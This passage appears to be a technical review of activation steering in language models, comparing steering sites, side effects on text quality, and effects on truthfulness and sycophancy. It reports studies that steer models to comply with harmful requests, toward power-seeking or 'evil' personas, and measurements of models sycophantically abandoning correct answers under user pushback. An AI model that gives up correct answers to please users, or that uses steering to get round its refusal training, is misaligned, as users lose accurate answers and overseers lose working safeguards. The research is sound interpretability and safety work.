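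Activation length still affects how well the model works. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations to a set cosine, then changed only their length. Perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy, rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. The table shows perplexity as a multiple of its unsteered value and the change in task score in percentage points.

| Cosine with the concept | Perplexity, original length | Perplexity, 20% longer | Task score, original length | Task score, 20% longer |
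|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

Lengthening the activations mattered mainly when the steering was already too strong to be useful. At a cosine of 0.7, it cut perplexity by almost half, but perplexity was still 84 times its normal level. At 0.3, where the damage was moderate and most of the task gain was already present, it made almost no difference.

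The transformer's layout suggests another explanation besides the loss of room that the researchers suspect. In Llama and Qwen models, activations are normalised before they enter each attention or MLP block, so their length doesn't affect what the block computes. The block then adds its output to the unnormalised stream, and the same addition has less effect on a longer stream. If strong steering makes later blocks produce unsuitable outputs, a longer stream would therefore weaken their effect. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

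The side effects of steering can differ even when cosine and length are the same. In another test, Aparin and Gaintseva held the projection, cosine and length fixed and turned the part of the activation perpendicular to the target direction by 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. This raised perplexity by a further 22% to 23% on average.

These findings may not carry over to heads, because the model doesn't normalise a head's output before the output projection.

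### When the measures disagree with judged behaviour

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues recorded internal measures while steering whole layers against malicious system prompts. They used three main measures, all calculated on the first 50 tokens of each reply:

- Target distance is the projection in standard deviations, measured relative to examples with the trait.
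- L2 divergence is the length of the change in the activation, $\lVert h' - h \rVert$.
- Cross-entropy records how poorly the unsteered model, given an aligned system prompt, predicts the steered reply.

With a fixed shift, target distance and L2 divergence grew steadily with $\alpha$, which follows from the arithmetic. With target and mirror projection, L2 divergence stayed roughly level and target distance grew much less.

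In Llama-3.3-70B, cross-entropy was often lowest near the strength that the researchers had chosen from the judge model's scores. This was true for target projection, mirror projection and the fixed shift toward compassion. With the fixed shift toward honesty, however, cross-entropy rose at higher strengths, although the researchers had chosen a strength of 4 on a scale that ended at 5.

Target distance poorly predicted which steering rule worked best. In Llama, target projection scored 77 for honesty and the fixed shift scored 75, although target projection moved activations only about a third as far. The contrast was sharper for compassion in Qwen3.6-27B, where the fixed shift reached a target distance of about 100 at its highest strength while the other two rules stayed near zero. The judge gave the fixed shift 71 at its chosen setting and the other two rules 77 and 78 at theirs.

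In Qwen, cross-entropy did not reflect the improvement in honesty. The judge's honesty score rose from 31 to 66 under target projection and to 54 under mirror projection, but cross-entropy stayed near its value for the malicious replies. This may be because an honest admission can use words that the aligned model would not have chosen, or can come after the first 50 tokens.

In the ten-turn compassion test described earlier, target distance also did not reflect the decline in coherence, because it stayed high and steady under a fixed shift.

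Herbster and colleagues also used sentence embeddings, which are vectors that summarise meaning, to compare the steered replies with those of an aligned run. In Llama, similarity peaked when they steered layers 23 to 26 for honesty and around layer 29 for compassion. The judge's scores had indicated layers 26 and 29, respectively. This agreement is better evidence than target distance because adding a vector doesn't guarantee that the text will resemble an aligned reply.

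### Refusal steering works mostly through values

A vector added to the residual stream can change which tokens later heads attend to, through their queries and keys, or what information they pass on, through their values. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) separated these two effects in a study of refusal, *What Drives Representation Steering?*

Researchers steered one whole layer in each of three models, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. Adding the difference of means made the models refuse 100 harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with 100 harmful ones.

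To freeze the attention weights, they ran the model without steering before generating each new token and saved every head's weights. They then ran it with steering but substituted the saved weights. They froze the values in the same way. In two further tests, they removed only the steering vector's direct contribution to the values in one and to the MLP inputs in the other.

| What the researchers blocked | Average loss of steering effect (percentage points) |
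|---|---|
| Changes in attention weights | 8.8 |
| All changes in values | 64.0 |
| The vector's direct contribution to values | 47.0 |
| The vector's direct contribution to MLP inputs | 45.2 |

The paper gives the first figure as 8.83%. The losses ranged from 3 points for harmless requests in Gemma to 15 points for harmful requests in Llama, so attention weights had a small effect. The unsteered run also received the words that the steered model had already written, which could still influence attention, so the test blocked only the effect of the altered activations on attention.

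The result for values connects whole-layer steering with attention-head steering. Without normalisation, adding a vector $s$ to the residual stream at every token adds $W_V s$ to each of a head's values, and therefore to the head's output, whichever tokens it attends to. Normalisation changes only the size of this shift.

Whole-layer steering thus applies a nearly fixed shift to every later head, in a direction set by the model's weights. Of the 64 points lost when Cheng and colleagues froze the values, 47 came from removing this direct contribution. Shifting head outputs directly could plausibly produce much of the same effect, but they didn't test that, and they studied only refusal.

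### Steering queries can pull attention away from the question

Luo and colleagues reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that changes in attention weights are a main reason steering damages reasoning and retrieval. They added steering vectors to the queries of every head.

For each head, they defined the focus set as the smallest group of tokens that together receive 80% of its attention. In contexts averaging about 250 tokens, these sets had fewer than 30 tokens. The change in attention to the focus set $F$ is

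$$\Delta M = \sum_{s \in F} a'(t,s) - \sum_{s \in F} a(t,s)$$

where $a$ and $a'$ are the attention weights before and after steering. A negative value means that attention has moved to tokens the head normally gives little weight, an effect the researchers call attention rerouting.

Llama-3.1-8B was steered toward power-seeking on unrelated tasks, and attention on the focus set was measured for each head at each generation step. In 31% of these cases, the head lost at least 10% of its attention on the focus set, and in 10% of cases it lost at least 25%.

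With stronger steering, accuracy on 100 grade-school maths problems fell from 75% to 53%. In 11% of the answers, the model wrongly stated that the problem lacked necessary information. For example, one problem included the price of a pizza delivery, but the steered model wrote that the price wasn't provided.

Their remedy, key-orthogonal projection, removes from the steering vector the main directions in which the keys of focus tokens differ from those of other tokens. It does this only in the fifth of heads where steering is most likely to reroute attention. Accuracy on the maths problems recovered to 70%, and false claims of missing information fell to 1%. The power-seeking score, on a scale from 1 to 4, was 2.43, compared with 2.50 for ordinary query steering and 1.15 without steering.

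The projection also shortens the steering vectors, which could have explained the recovery. To check this, the researchers shortened the original vectors by the same amount without changing their directions. Truthfulness was almost the same, at 64.5 with the shortened vectors and 64.1 with the projection, but average accuracy on maths and common-sense questions was 36.4% with the shortened vectors and 62.6% with the projection. The removed directions therefore caused most of the damage. This comparison is stronger evidence than a correlation between rerouting and lost accuracy.

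### Both findings can hold

The two studies steered different parts of the model and measured different outcomes. Changing a head's queries can help or harm the model only by changing that head's attention weights. A vector added to the residual stream also affects values and MLPs, so it can produce refusal mainly through them and still disturb attention that the model needs for other tasks.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether refusal steering still works when attention is frozen, but not whether freezing attention protects other abilities. Luo and colleagues tested other abilities but left residual-stream steering and other sites for later work. The results are compatible, but they don't show how much of the damage from residual-stream steering comes from rerouting attention.

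To measure how much of the accuracy loss from steering comes from rerouted attention, a researcher could steer the residual stream with the attention weights frozen, then test both the target trait and accuracy on unrelated problems. If accuracy recovered while the trait remained, rerouting would be an avoidable side effect. If accuracy stayed low, most of the loss would come through values or MLPs.

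The same experiment would be useful for heads, because ITI's damage could come from rerouting in later layers or from the altered content of the head outputs. When Luo and colleagues applied ITI to all heads instead of a selected few, accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 75.2% to 20.6%, similar to the 22.5% they found with query steering. They chose each method's strength to maximise the target behaviour, so gentler steering on fewer heads would probably reduce accuracy less.

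Refusal may also depend less on attention than other behaviours do. Studies of models that process images or sound found larger changes in attention. In *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025), steering vectors that changed a model's reliance on an image also changed its attention to image tokens, and did so more effectively than rewording the prompt. In *Steering Where to Listen* (2026), vectors derived from instructions changed the share of attention on audio tokens, especially in later layers, while vectors derived from audio barely changed it. These measurements show that steering changed attention, but not that the change in behaviour depended on the change in attention.

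### Measuring the response after steering heads

The test for inverted directions that Torop and colleagues developed already measures how later heads respond when one head is steered. If $S$ is the projection of a later head's output on that head's own difference of means, the inner-product response to strength $\alpha$ is

$$\kappa_\alpha = \frac{\text{average of } (S_{\text{steered}} - S_{\text{unsteered}})}{\text{standard deviation of } S_{\text{unsteered}}}$$

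If steering lowers a later head's average projection by 0.2 and that projection's normal standard deviation is 0.4, the response is −0.5. Torop and colleagues treat a negative response as a sign of inversion, not its cause.

Part of a later head's response to steering can be calculated directly from the weights. The vector $W_i\delta_i$ from the steered head passes through the later head's value matrix $W_V$ and, ignoring normalisation, changes that head's projection by $u_{\text{later}} \cdot W_V W_i \delta_i$. Subtracting this amount from the measured change would show how much the rest of the network amplifies or counteracts the shift.

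Luo and colleagues' measure of rerouting would also work for attention-head steering if applied to the layers above the steered heads. Steering in random directions, with added vectors of the same length, provides a baseline for both measures.

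## What steering does to the quality of the text

Steering can give a model the intended trait but make its writing worse. As steering gets stronger, the model may repeat itself, ramble, make grammatical errors, fail to follow instructions or get facts wrong that it previously got right. Researchers measure these failures in different ways, and each measure is incomplete.

| Failure | Measure that can detect it | What the measure can miss |
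|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Distinct-2, the number of different word pairs divided by the number of all word pairs | Varied nonsense |
| Vagueness and rambling | Coherence, scored by a judge model | Loss of knowledge or ability |
| Broken grammar | Perplexity of the text under the unsteered model | Loops, which are easy to predict |
| Ignored instructions | IFEval, a test with checkable instructions such as a word limit | Replies that obey the instruction but make little sense |
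| Lost knowledge | MMLU, the multiple-choice exam | Faults that appear only in longer text |

The text "like like like like like" has four word pairs, all identical, so its Distinct-2 is 0.25.

Papers compute perplexity in two ways. Some run the steered model on ordinary text, as Li and colleagues did with web pages, to measure how much steering has damaged its predictions. Others have the steered model generate text, then measure how well the unsteered model predicts it. The second method can mislead because repetitive text can score very well. If the unsteered model gives each repeated word a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is $1/0.9 \approx 1.1$, far lower than for normal prose.

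### Coherence can collapse while benchmarks stay level

Izawa and colleagues (ICML 2026) studied this problem by steering Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B toward and away from six personas. Three were related to safety (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating) and three to personality (humorous, passionate and a "loser" who expects every effort to fail).

For each persona, the researchers wrote or borrowed five pairs of system prompts. One prompt in each pair asked for the persona and the other for neutral behaviour. They combined these prompts with 20 questions to get 200 responses, averaged the activations over all the tokens of each response, and computed the difference of means. They tested on 20 other questions and steered every response token. GPT-4.1-mini scored each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers averaged the results over five runs.

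The first experiments steered whole layers by adding the vector to the residual stream. Each score in the table is for a single reply from Qwen to one of two questions, one about recycling and the other about a missed deadline. Qwen also had a system prompt with instructions to adopt the persona.

| α | Humorous reply: trait | Humorous reply: coherence | Defeatist reply: trait | Defeatist reply: coherence |
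|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 | 53.8 | 89.5 |
| 1.0 | 91.2 | 45.6 | 89.1 | 70.8 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 | 90.1 | 58.8 |
| 2.0 | 68.8 | 2.2 | 94.9 | 52.8 |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 | 95.8 | 37.1 |

At a strength of 1.5, the recycling advice was nearly unreadable, but the judge still rated it about as humorous as the unsteered version. By 2.5 it was mostly the word "like". As the strength increased, the defeatist reply became longer and more rambling while its trait score kept rising, so selecting by trait score alone would have picked the worst of the five defeatist replies.

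Coherence fell whether Izawa and colleagues amplified or suppressed a persona, but it fell at lower strengths and more steeply with amplification. Scores on the standard benchmarks mostly did not reflect this loss. MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the text was already incoherent. In Qwen, the perplexity of the generated text rose about equally in both directions, so it did not reflect the difference in coherence. In Llama, perplexity followed coherence more closely, though not exactly. IFEval scores declined modestly, and only at strengths above those where coherence collapsed.

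MMLU scores probably stay stable largely because of the test's format. A model usually answers with one letter, so errors can't build up from word to word. A model can therefore keep its score even if it can no longer write a sensible paragraph.

Judged coherence has the opposite weakness, because it can stay high while the model becomes less capable or more repetitive. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster and colleagues had a judge score fluency, structure and grammar. When they steered whole layers of Llama-3.3-70B toward honesty, coherence stayed above the 90% floor described earlier, but the fixed shift lowered scores on MMLU and on two tests of open-ended answers, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. In five-turn conversations about honesty, the fixed shift also kept replies coherent but produced the most repetition across turns, which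 a judge reading one reply at a time can't detect.

### Comparing five steering sites

Izawa and colleagues then tested whether steering a few heads would avoid the loss of coherence. They used the head contribution score described earlier to select three "style modulation heads" in each model: heads 3, 5 and 28 of layer 20 in Qwen, and heads 24, 30 and 32 of layer 14 in Llama. For hallucination in Qwen, they used three heads in layer 19 instead.

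They compared these heads with four other sites in the same layers: the residual stream after the MLP, the residual stream after attention, the whole attention output, and the style heads together with heads whose contributions point against the persona. They included the opposing heads in case these help keep the text coherent. At each site they amplified the trait under a neutral system prompt and suppressed it under a prompt that asked for the persona. With six personas, this gave twelve comparisons per model.

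Each site has a curve of trait against coherence, traced by increasing the strength. To reduce a curve to one number, let $t(c)$ be the highest trait score that any strength reached with a coherence of at least $c$. The score is the average of $t(c)$ over the acceptable range:

$$\mathrm{Score} = \frac{1}{c_{\max} - 80}\int_{80}^{c_{\max}} t(c)\,dc$$

Here $c_{\max}$ is the highest coherence that all five sites reached. Suppose it is 95 and a site has three settings, with trait and coherence scores of (10, 95), (40, 88) and (70, 60). The best usable trait score is 40 for $c$ between 80 and 88, and 10 for $c$ between 88 and 95, so the average is $(8 \times 40 + 7 \times 10)/15 = 26$. The third setting doesn't affect the average because its coherence is below 80.

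The three style heads scored highest in 11 of 12 comparisons in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. The table gives four examples. In the last column, a higher number means that steering suppressed humour more completely.

| Site | Qwen, more humorous | Llama, more defeatist | Llama, more hallucinating | Llama, less humorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the MLP | 17.8 | 40.4 | 26.4 | 40.7 |
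| Residual stream after attention | 29.6 | 45.6 | 56.3 | 94.0 |
| Whole attention output | 28.9 | 50.6 | 36.3 | 89.1 |
| Style heads | 60.7 | 53.8 | 38.5 | 100.0 |
| Style heads and opposing heads | 41.1 | 43.3 | 25.9 | 88.7 |

The style heads won by widely varying margins. For humour in Qwen, they scored about twice as high as either residual-stream site. For defeatism in Llama, they led the attention output by only 3.2 points, and the published scores have no error ranges.

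The style heads' three losses in Llama all came from amplifying the safety-related personas, where they came second to steering the residual stream after attention. These losses depend partly on how one summarises the curves. Izawa and colleagues also scored the lower edge of each curve, and by that measure the style heads won 11 comparisons in Qwen and 10 in Llama, including evil and sycophancy. Only the loss on hallucination appeared under both measures.

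### How far the result reaches

The coherence score may penalize a model for inventing facts even when the experimenters are steering it to hallucinate. The judge's instructions reserve a score of 100 for answers with "no hallucinations or other signs of confusion", but they also allow a completely incorrect answer to score 100.

A bigger problem is that the judge's coherence scores were validated only on easy comparisons. Three people compared 60 pairs of responses for each score and agreed with GPT-4.1-mini 92.8% of the time on the trait and 91.7% on coherence. But each coherence pair had one response scored above 80 and one scored between 10 and 30. The site comparison uses only coherence scores above 80, so it depends on much finer distinctions, and the judge could be unreliable at those despite the high agreement on this test.

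Steering the style heads preserved MMLU and IFEval scores best when the aim was to suppress a trait, but steering the residual stream sometimes lowered both scores less when the aim was to amplify a safety-related trait. The lay summary that accompanies the ICML paper describes the method as "perfectly preserving" the model's ability to write clear and logical text, but the paper's appendix calls an eventual collapse in coherence inevitable, whichever site is steered.

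Izawa and colleagues found that switching off Qwen's style heads weakened the persona but left coherence and MMLU scores steady. Those scores also held steady when they switched off random heads, so the stability is not specific to the style heads, though they interpret it as a separation between style and knowledge.

Two larger models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, also had heads that contributed strongly to persona, but these were spread across several layers. In Gemma, steering the whole attention output of any one of six layers amplified personas considerably without lowering coherence, even at the highest trait score. Steering individual heads may therefore have less benefit for coherence in a model like Gemma, and finding the right heads in a larger model would require searching more layers.

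### Unrelated content or a smaller dose

Izawa and colleagues suspect that head steering has an advantage because steering the residual stream amplifies unrelated material, which they call noise. A fixed shift can't literally amplify what is in the stream, because it adds the same vector whatever the stream contains. The unrelated material would have to be in the added vector.

The formulas support this reading. In Qwen and Llama, four of the five sites change the residual stream at exactly the same point:

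$$x' = x + \sum_{j=1}^{H} W_j o_j + \alpha v$$

Only the vector $v$ differs. For steering the attention output, $v$ is $\sum_j W_j\Delta_j$ over all heads, where $\Delta_j$ is the difference of means in head $j$. For steering the style heads, it is the same sum over just those three heads. For steering the stream after attention, $v$ is the difference of means of the whole stream, which includes everything that differed between the two sets of responses in earlier layers. So the experiment mostly compares vectors, although the paper presents it as a comparison of places to steer.

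A simpler explanation is that steering three heads is a weaker intervention at the same $\alpha$, so it does less damage. Izawa and colleagues found that the trait rose more gradually with $\alpha$ when they steered heads, so they extended the range of strengths from 10 to 14.

But the score compares whole curves, so a smaller dose alone should not improve it. Suppose the vector from the three heads pointed the same way as the vector from the whole attention output but were half as long. Steering the heads at $\alpha = 8$ would then be identical to steering the attention output at $\alpha = 4$. Both sites would give the same curve of trait against coherence, but the heads would need twice the $\alpha$ to reach each point on it.

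A smaller dose can raise the score in one way, by sampling the curve more finely. Suppose that in the earlier example a gentler site also produced a setting with a trait score of 30 and a coherence of 92, on the same curve. The score would rise from 26 to 31 with no real improvement in the trade-off. Finer sampling could explain a three-point lead, as with defeatism in Llama, but probably not the gap between 60.7 and 28.9.

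The opposing heads are further evidence against the dose explanation. Adding them reduces the push along the layer's trait vector, because their contributions point the other way. If a gentler push protected the text, the scores should have held up, but they fell in all four examples in the table. The vector's contents therefore seem to matter more than its length, and the narrower version of the noise explanation fits the data better. In Qwen, the contributions of the layer's other 25 heads evidently made the trade-off for humour worse.

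A direct test would add vectors of equal length at the same point, over a fine grid of strengths. It would also include random vectors of that length, to measure how much damage comes from size alone. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) used similar controls when steering 22 heads in a Qwen model. One control gave each head a random direction of matched length, and another shuffled the real directions among the heads. The real directions had clearly different effects from the random ones ($p < 10^{-12}$), but the study measured these effects on reasoning tasks. Using the same controls to measure coherence would do much to settle the question, provided the combined vectors were also matched in length, for the reason given earlier.

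In other comparisons of steering sites, differences in steering strength could more easily explain the results. In *HACK* (2025), a study of hallucinations, steering the residual stream greatly reduced factual accuracy, while steering 48 heads at $\alpha = 5$ reduced it least. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) also found that steering attention heads worked better than steering the residual stream or the MLPs, as measured by the accuracy of the model's answers. Because these results come from a few chosen strengths, they can't show whether attention heads are a better site or were just steered more weakly.

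### Invented facts in summaries

Steering can damage summaries in ways that a coherence score can easily miss. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered the residual stream of 13 models, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, while the models summarised conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They computed difference-of-means vectors for topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability, each from 100 contrasting examples. A steering strength of 1 adds the full vector.

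Above a strength of about 2 in either direction, quality fell substantially in all the models. At first, the summaries contained invented facts that fit the steering target. For example, a model steered toward positive sentiment might report a happy event that was not in the article. Invented facts were much more common with sentiment than with readability, presumably because a model can simplify a sentence without changing its content. At higher strengths, the models repeated words associated with the target.

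The second stage fits Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theory of steering strength, in which probability eventually collapses onto a few tokens. They expect a "sweet spot" before that point, where the model favours the target's tokens but still has many words to choose from. Even there, a summary can be false despite its varied vocabulary, as in the first stage.

Braun and colleagues also compared each summary with a human-written one using ROUGE, which counts shared words and phrases, and BERTScore, which compares meaning. For sentiment in Llama 8B, these scores were stable between strengths of −1.5 and 1.5 and declined outside that range. At moderate strengths, Distinct-2 was the most sensitive measure of the text itself. None of these measures checks claims against the article, so a false detail that changes only a few words of an otherwise accurate summary may barely affect the scores.

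Toxicity was the hardest property to steer. The models produced almost no toxic text below a strength of 2, but the quality of Llama 8B's text dropped sharply once the strength exceeded 1. The toxic text was often a loop of toxic words. Safety training had made it difficult to get coherent toxic text by steering alone.

Prompting had a negligible effect on quality, but gave weaker control than steering in small models. On news articles, prompting for optimism raised Llama 1B's average sentiment from −0.08 to 0.27, while steering at a strength of 2 raised it to 0.79. Combining the two was the best compromise. In Gemma 12B, steering with a suitable prompt at a strength of only 0.5 shifted sentiment as far as steering alone did at about 1.5. A strength of 0.5 is well below the level at which quality usually suffers, although at a given strength the combination reduced quality somewhat more than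 steering alone.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), which studied activation steering in general rather than attention heads specifically, reports a larger gap between steering and prompting across 50 behaviours. Average coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Topical relevance, which measures whether the reply addresses the question, was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two kinds of prompt. These averages cover all trials, so they may understate what well-tuned steering can do. Results were worst for behaviours that depend on knowledge, such as imitating public figures.

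### Quality when steering toward values

Studies of value steering show that the choice of measure can change how a method is judged. In *VISPA*, Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) steered whole layers, from the 10th to the 25th, so that two Llama models would comment on a situation from the standpoint of values such as justice or tradition. They tried three methods: principal components, differences of means, and a probe's direction with the smallest push that satisfied the probe.

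| Method | Average length | Repetition (%) | Gibberish (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with smallest sufficient push | 131.1 | 17.3 | 0.7 |
| Principal component | 103.6 | 0.3 | 6.8 |
| Difference of means | 43.1 | 15.3 | 11.9 |

Of the three methods, the probe method produces the least gibberish but the most repetition. Zheng and colleagues found a perplexity of 16.05 with steering and 13.98 without, and concluded that the damage was minimal. That 15% increase looks modest. The repetition rate is more concerning, but the table doesn't include the unsteered model, so one can't tell how much of the repetition came from steering. Averaged over the methods, the gibberish rate ranged from 0% for spirituality to 11.8% for truthfulness, so text quality when steering toward one value doesn't reliably predict quality for another.

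Steering can also spoil responses that were already satisfactory. *VIAS* (Mittal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) steered the residual stream at one layer to make models follow an organisation's values, such as confidentiality. Its steering methods preserved 95% to 98% of the cases in which the unsteered model had complied. Qwen2.5-7B already complied in 86.7% of cases, so losing 2% to 5% of those lowered overall compliance by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Without a prompt listing the values, the main methods corrected 21% to 24% of the failures, which raised compliance by about 3 points. Because the gains and losses nearly cancelled, reporting only the corrected failures would have greatly overstated the benefit. Mittal and colleagues' own method raised overall compliance by just 0.7 points, to 87.4%.

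### A minimum set of checks

The following checks cover the failures described above. Each should steer the same tokens at the same strength as the intended application and compare the results with those of the unsteered model.

1. Have a judge score the trait, coherence and relevance separately, on full-length replies, at every strength tested. Plot the trait against coherence so that readers can compare methods at equal quality.
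2. Measure Distinct-2 within replies and, for conversations, the share of four-word sequences that recur from earlier turns. Switch off any repetition penalty first, such as the one that Eshraghi and colleagues used, because it hides this symptom.
3. Report perplexity on ordinary text as well as on the steered output, and never use a low value on the output as evidence of quality without the repetition rate beside it.
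4. Run IFEval and MMLU. Losses on them are informative, but stable scores do not show that longer replies remain coherent.
5. Check factual claims against the source when the model summarises or answers from a document.
6. Count the previously good responses that steering spoiled along with the bad ones it corrected.
7. Ask people to compare responses that the judge scored only a few points apart, near the setting one intends to use.

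A comparison between steering heads and steering whole layers also needs closely spaced strengths at each site and random vectors of the same length as the steering vectors. It should include a suitable prompt, both alone and combined with weak steering, because in the summarisation experiments prompting lowered the steering strength needed and barely reduced quality by itself.

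## Effects on honesty, sycophancy and safety

A steered reply can be fluent and still be false, evasive or flattering. A model that says Sydney is the capital of Australia because it learned this from its training data is incorrect but not dishonest. A model that would normally answer Canberra is dishonest if it says Sydney because its instructions tell it to mislead, and sycophantic if it switches to Sydney because the user insists. Steering can make a model more accurate, more honest, less sycophantic or better at refusing the right requests without changing the other behaviours.

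### Truthfulness on newer models

ITI made 2023 models repeat fewer misconceptions on TruthfulQA. Zhan and colleagues tested it on later models alongside REAL, their own method for choosing heads. GPT-5-mini judged the written answers.

| Model | Method | Truthful (%) | Informative (%) | Combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | No steering | 33.3 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| | ITI | 54.6 | 6.2 | 3.4 |
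| | REAL | 77.6 | 27.6 | 21.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No steering | 76.1 | 22.7 | 17.2 |
| | ITI | 57.5 | 25.8 | 14.8 |
| | REAL | 80.6 | 39.8 | 32.1 |

In Qwen, REAL raised truthfulness by 4.5 points over no steering, to 80.6%, and nearly doubled the combined score, to 32.1, mainly because more answers were informative. Its gains over ITI were larger because ITI had made the model worse, with truthfulness of 57.5% and a combined score of 14.8. The judge was very strict about informativeness, so these scores can't be compared with those from earlier papers.

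ITI also did badly on the multiple-choice version. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ranked a true answer first on 40.2% of questions without steering, 24.5% with ITI and 44.4% with REAL. The evidence that ITI failed is weaker for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where it lowered this share from 38.6% to 36.7% but raised the total probability on true answers from 57.1% to 58.6%.

### Is grouped-query attention to blame?

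Zhan and colleagues suggest that ITI probably failed on these models because of their grouped-query attention, but they report no experiment in the main text to support this. Their own results count against a simple version of the idea. REAL worked on the same models by adding the same kind of vector at the same place, so grouped-query attention doesn't prevent head steering. ITI also slightly lowered both multiple-choice scores in Llama2-13B-Chat, which uses the original form of attention.

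Grouping could still matter indirectly. Heads that share values may produce similar outputs, so a ranking by probe accuracy might select several heads that carry the same information.

Excessive strength may also explain ITI's failure on Qwen. In Llama2-7B-Chat, ITI's multiple-choice score peaked at 35.2% at a strength of 10, then fell to 32.1% at 15 and 26.1% at 20. The main results appear to use 15. At its best strength, REAL scored 38.1% when it steered every chosen head equally and 42.8% when it steered higher-scoring heads more, so its lead over ITI depends partly on how it distributes the strength. Testing a range of strengths on Qwen, starting near zero, and checking for inverted directions would show whether ITI fails there at every strength.

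REAL may also help models answer correctly on other tests. Steering the heads chosen on TruthfulQA improved exact-match accuracy on MQuAKE and CLUTRR, which require combining several facts or relationships.

### Keeping a right answer when the user objects

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* tested sycophancy by asking a model TruthfulQA questions and then challenging each answer with a mild objection such as "are you sure?". The sycophancy rate is the share of initially correct answers that became wrong. To reduce it, the researchers trained a probe on each head to recognise conversations in which the model gave in, then used ITI's formula to steer the heads with the most accurate probes away from giving in.

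| Method | Gemma-3-4B: first answer right (%) | Second right (%) | Sycophancy rate (%) | Llama-3.2-3B: first answer right (%) | Second right (%) | Sycophancy rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 52.4 | 42.6 | 40.7 | 51.8 | 37.2 | 51.7 |
| System prompt | 62.8 | 48.1 | 40.7 | 58.5 | 48.2 | 37.5 |
| Heads, random directions | 50.0 | 42.7 | 45.1 | 54.2 | 39.0 | 42.7 |
| Heads, probe directions | 54.8 | 53.6 | 34.4 | 51.2 | 49.3 | 25.0 |
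| Residual stream | 51.8 | 46.9 | 41.2 | 52.4 | 39.0 | 44.2 |

These percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA. If that is the size, head steering reduced Llama's reversals from 44 of 85 right answers to 21 of 84. This is a large effect, but steering in random directions produced about a third of it. Gemma's reversals fell only from 35 of 86 to 31 of 90, a difference that chance could easily produce.

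Gemma's second answers nevertheless improved, from 70 right to 88. Of the 18 extra right answers, eight came from the model keeping a right first answer and ten from it correcting a wrong one after the objection. In Llama, such corrections fell from 20 to 18. A model that never changed its answers would have a sycophancy rate of zero but would never correct a mistake, so the rate should be reported with the accuracy of both the first and second answers.

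The settings tuned on TruthfulQA also reduced sycophancy on other question sets, though by less. On MMLU, the sycophancy rate fell from 52.0% to 44.4% in Gemma and from 63.9% to 58.8% in Llama. A system prompt did marginally better in Llama, at 58.3%. On ARC, a set of science questions, Gemma's rate barely changed and Llama's fell from 53.4% to 46.7%.

Steering Gemma along ITI's truthful direction made its answers more accurate both before and after pushback, but hardly changed how often it abandoned a correct answer. Only about a third of the 32 best heads for truthfulness were also among the 32 best for resisting pressure. Avoiding misconceptions and resisting pressure therefore seem to need different interventions, at least in this model.

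### Knowing the answer and agreeing anyway

Switching heads off gives further evidence that a model's deference to users is separate from its knowledge. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, ranked heads by how much their contribution to the residual stream changed between true and false statements, and again by how much it changed between prompts in which the user's opinion was right or wrong. Switching off the heads that ranked highly on both lists in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging facts barely changed, from 69% to 70%.

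Accuracy also changed little in Qwen2.5-32B, from 68.5% before to 67.5% after. In Qwen3-8B it was 50% both times, which is chance on true-or-false judgements, so that result is weak evidence of whether the model's knowledge was preserved.

In a study of twelve models, 40% to 87% of the top heads for detecting falsehood were also top heads for sycophancy. Another study found an overlap of one-third in Gemma-3-4B. The studies used different kinds of pressure and ranked heads differently, one by the size of their contribution and the other by probe accuracy, so it is unclear how much the two sets of heads overlap. Even a shared head may need a different direction for each trait.

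*CAUSM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) chooses heads using learned weights instead of probes. With the model frozen, it learns a weight for each head so that the loss on the right answer changes as little as possible when the user's stated preference changes, then ranks the heads by these weights. In each chosen head, it subtracts a multiple of the difference between the head's outputs under the original and altered preferences. Both prompts contain the same question, so this difference mainly reflects the preference. The paper reports that this reduces sycophancy more than competing methods.

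Lower sycophancy doesn't always mean more correct answers. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026) steered whole layers of five 8-billion-parameter models. Each prompt contained a four-option MMLU question and a fictitious expert who endorsed a wrong option. Sycophancy fell in all 30 combinations of model and prompt layout, in the best case from 96% to 25%.

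But a model choosing letters at random would also agree with the expert 25% of the time. The paper separately counts wrong answers that differ from the expert's, which is essential for telling whether the model resisted the expert or was confused. The formula as printed adds the direction of the influential tokens' effect instead of subtracting it, which should strengthen deference if the direction represents what the researchers intended. The researchers also tuned the layer and strength on a subset of the test questions.

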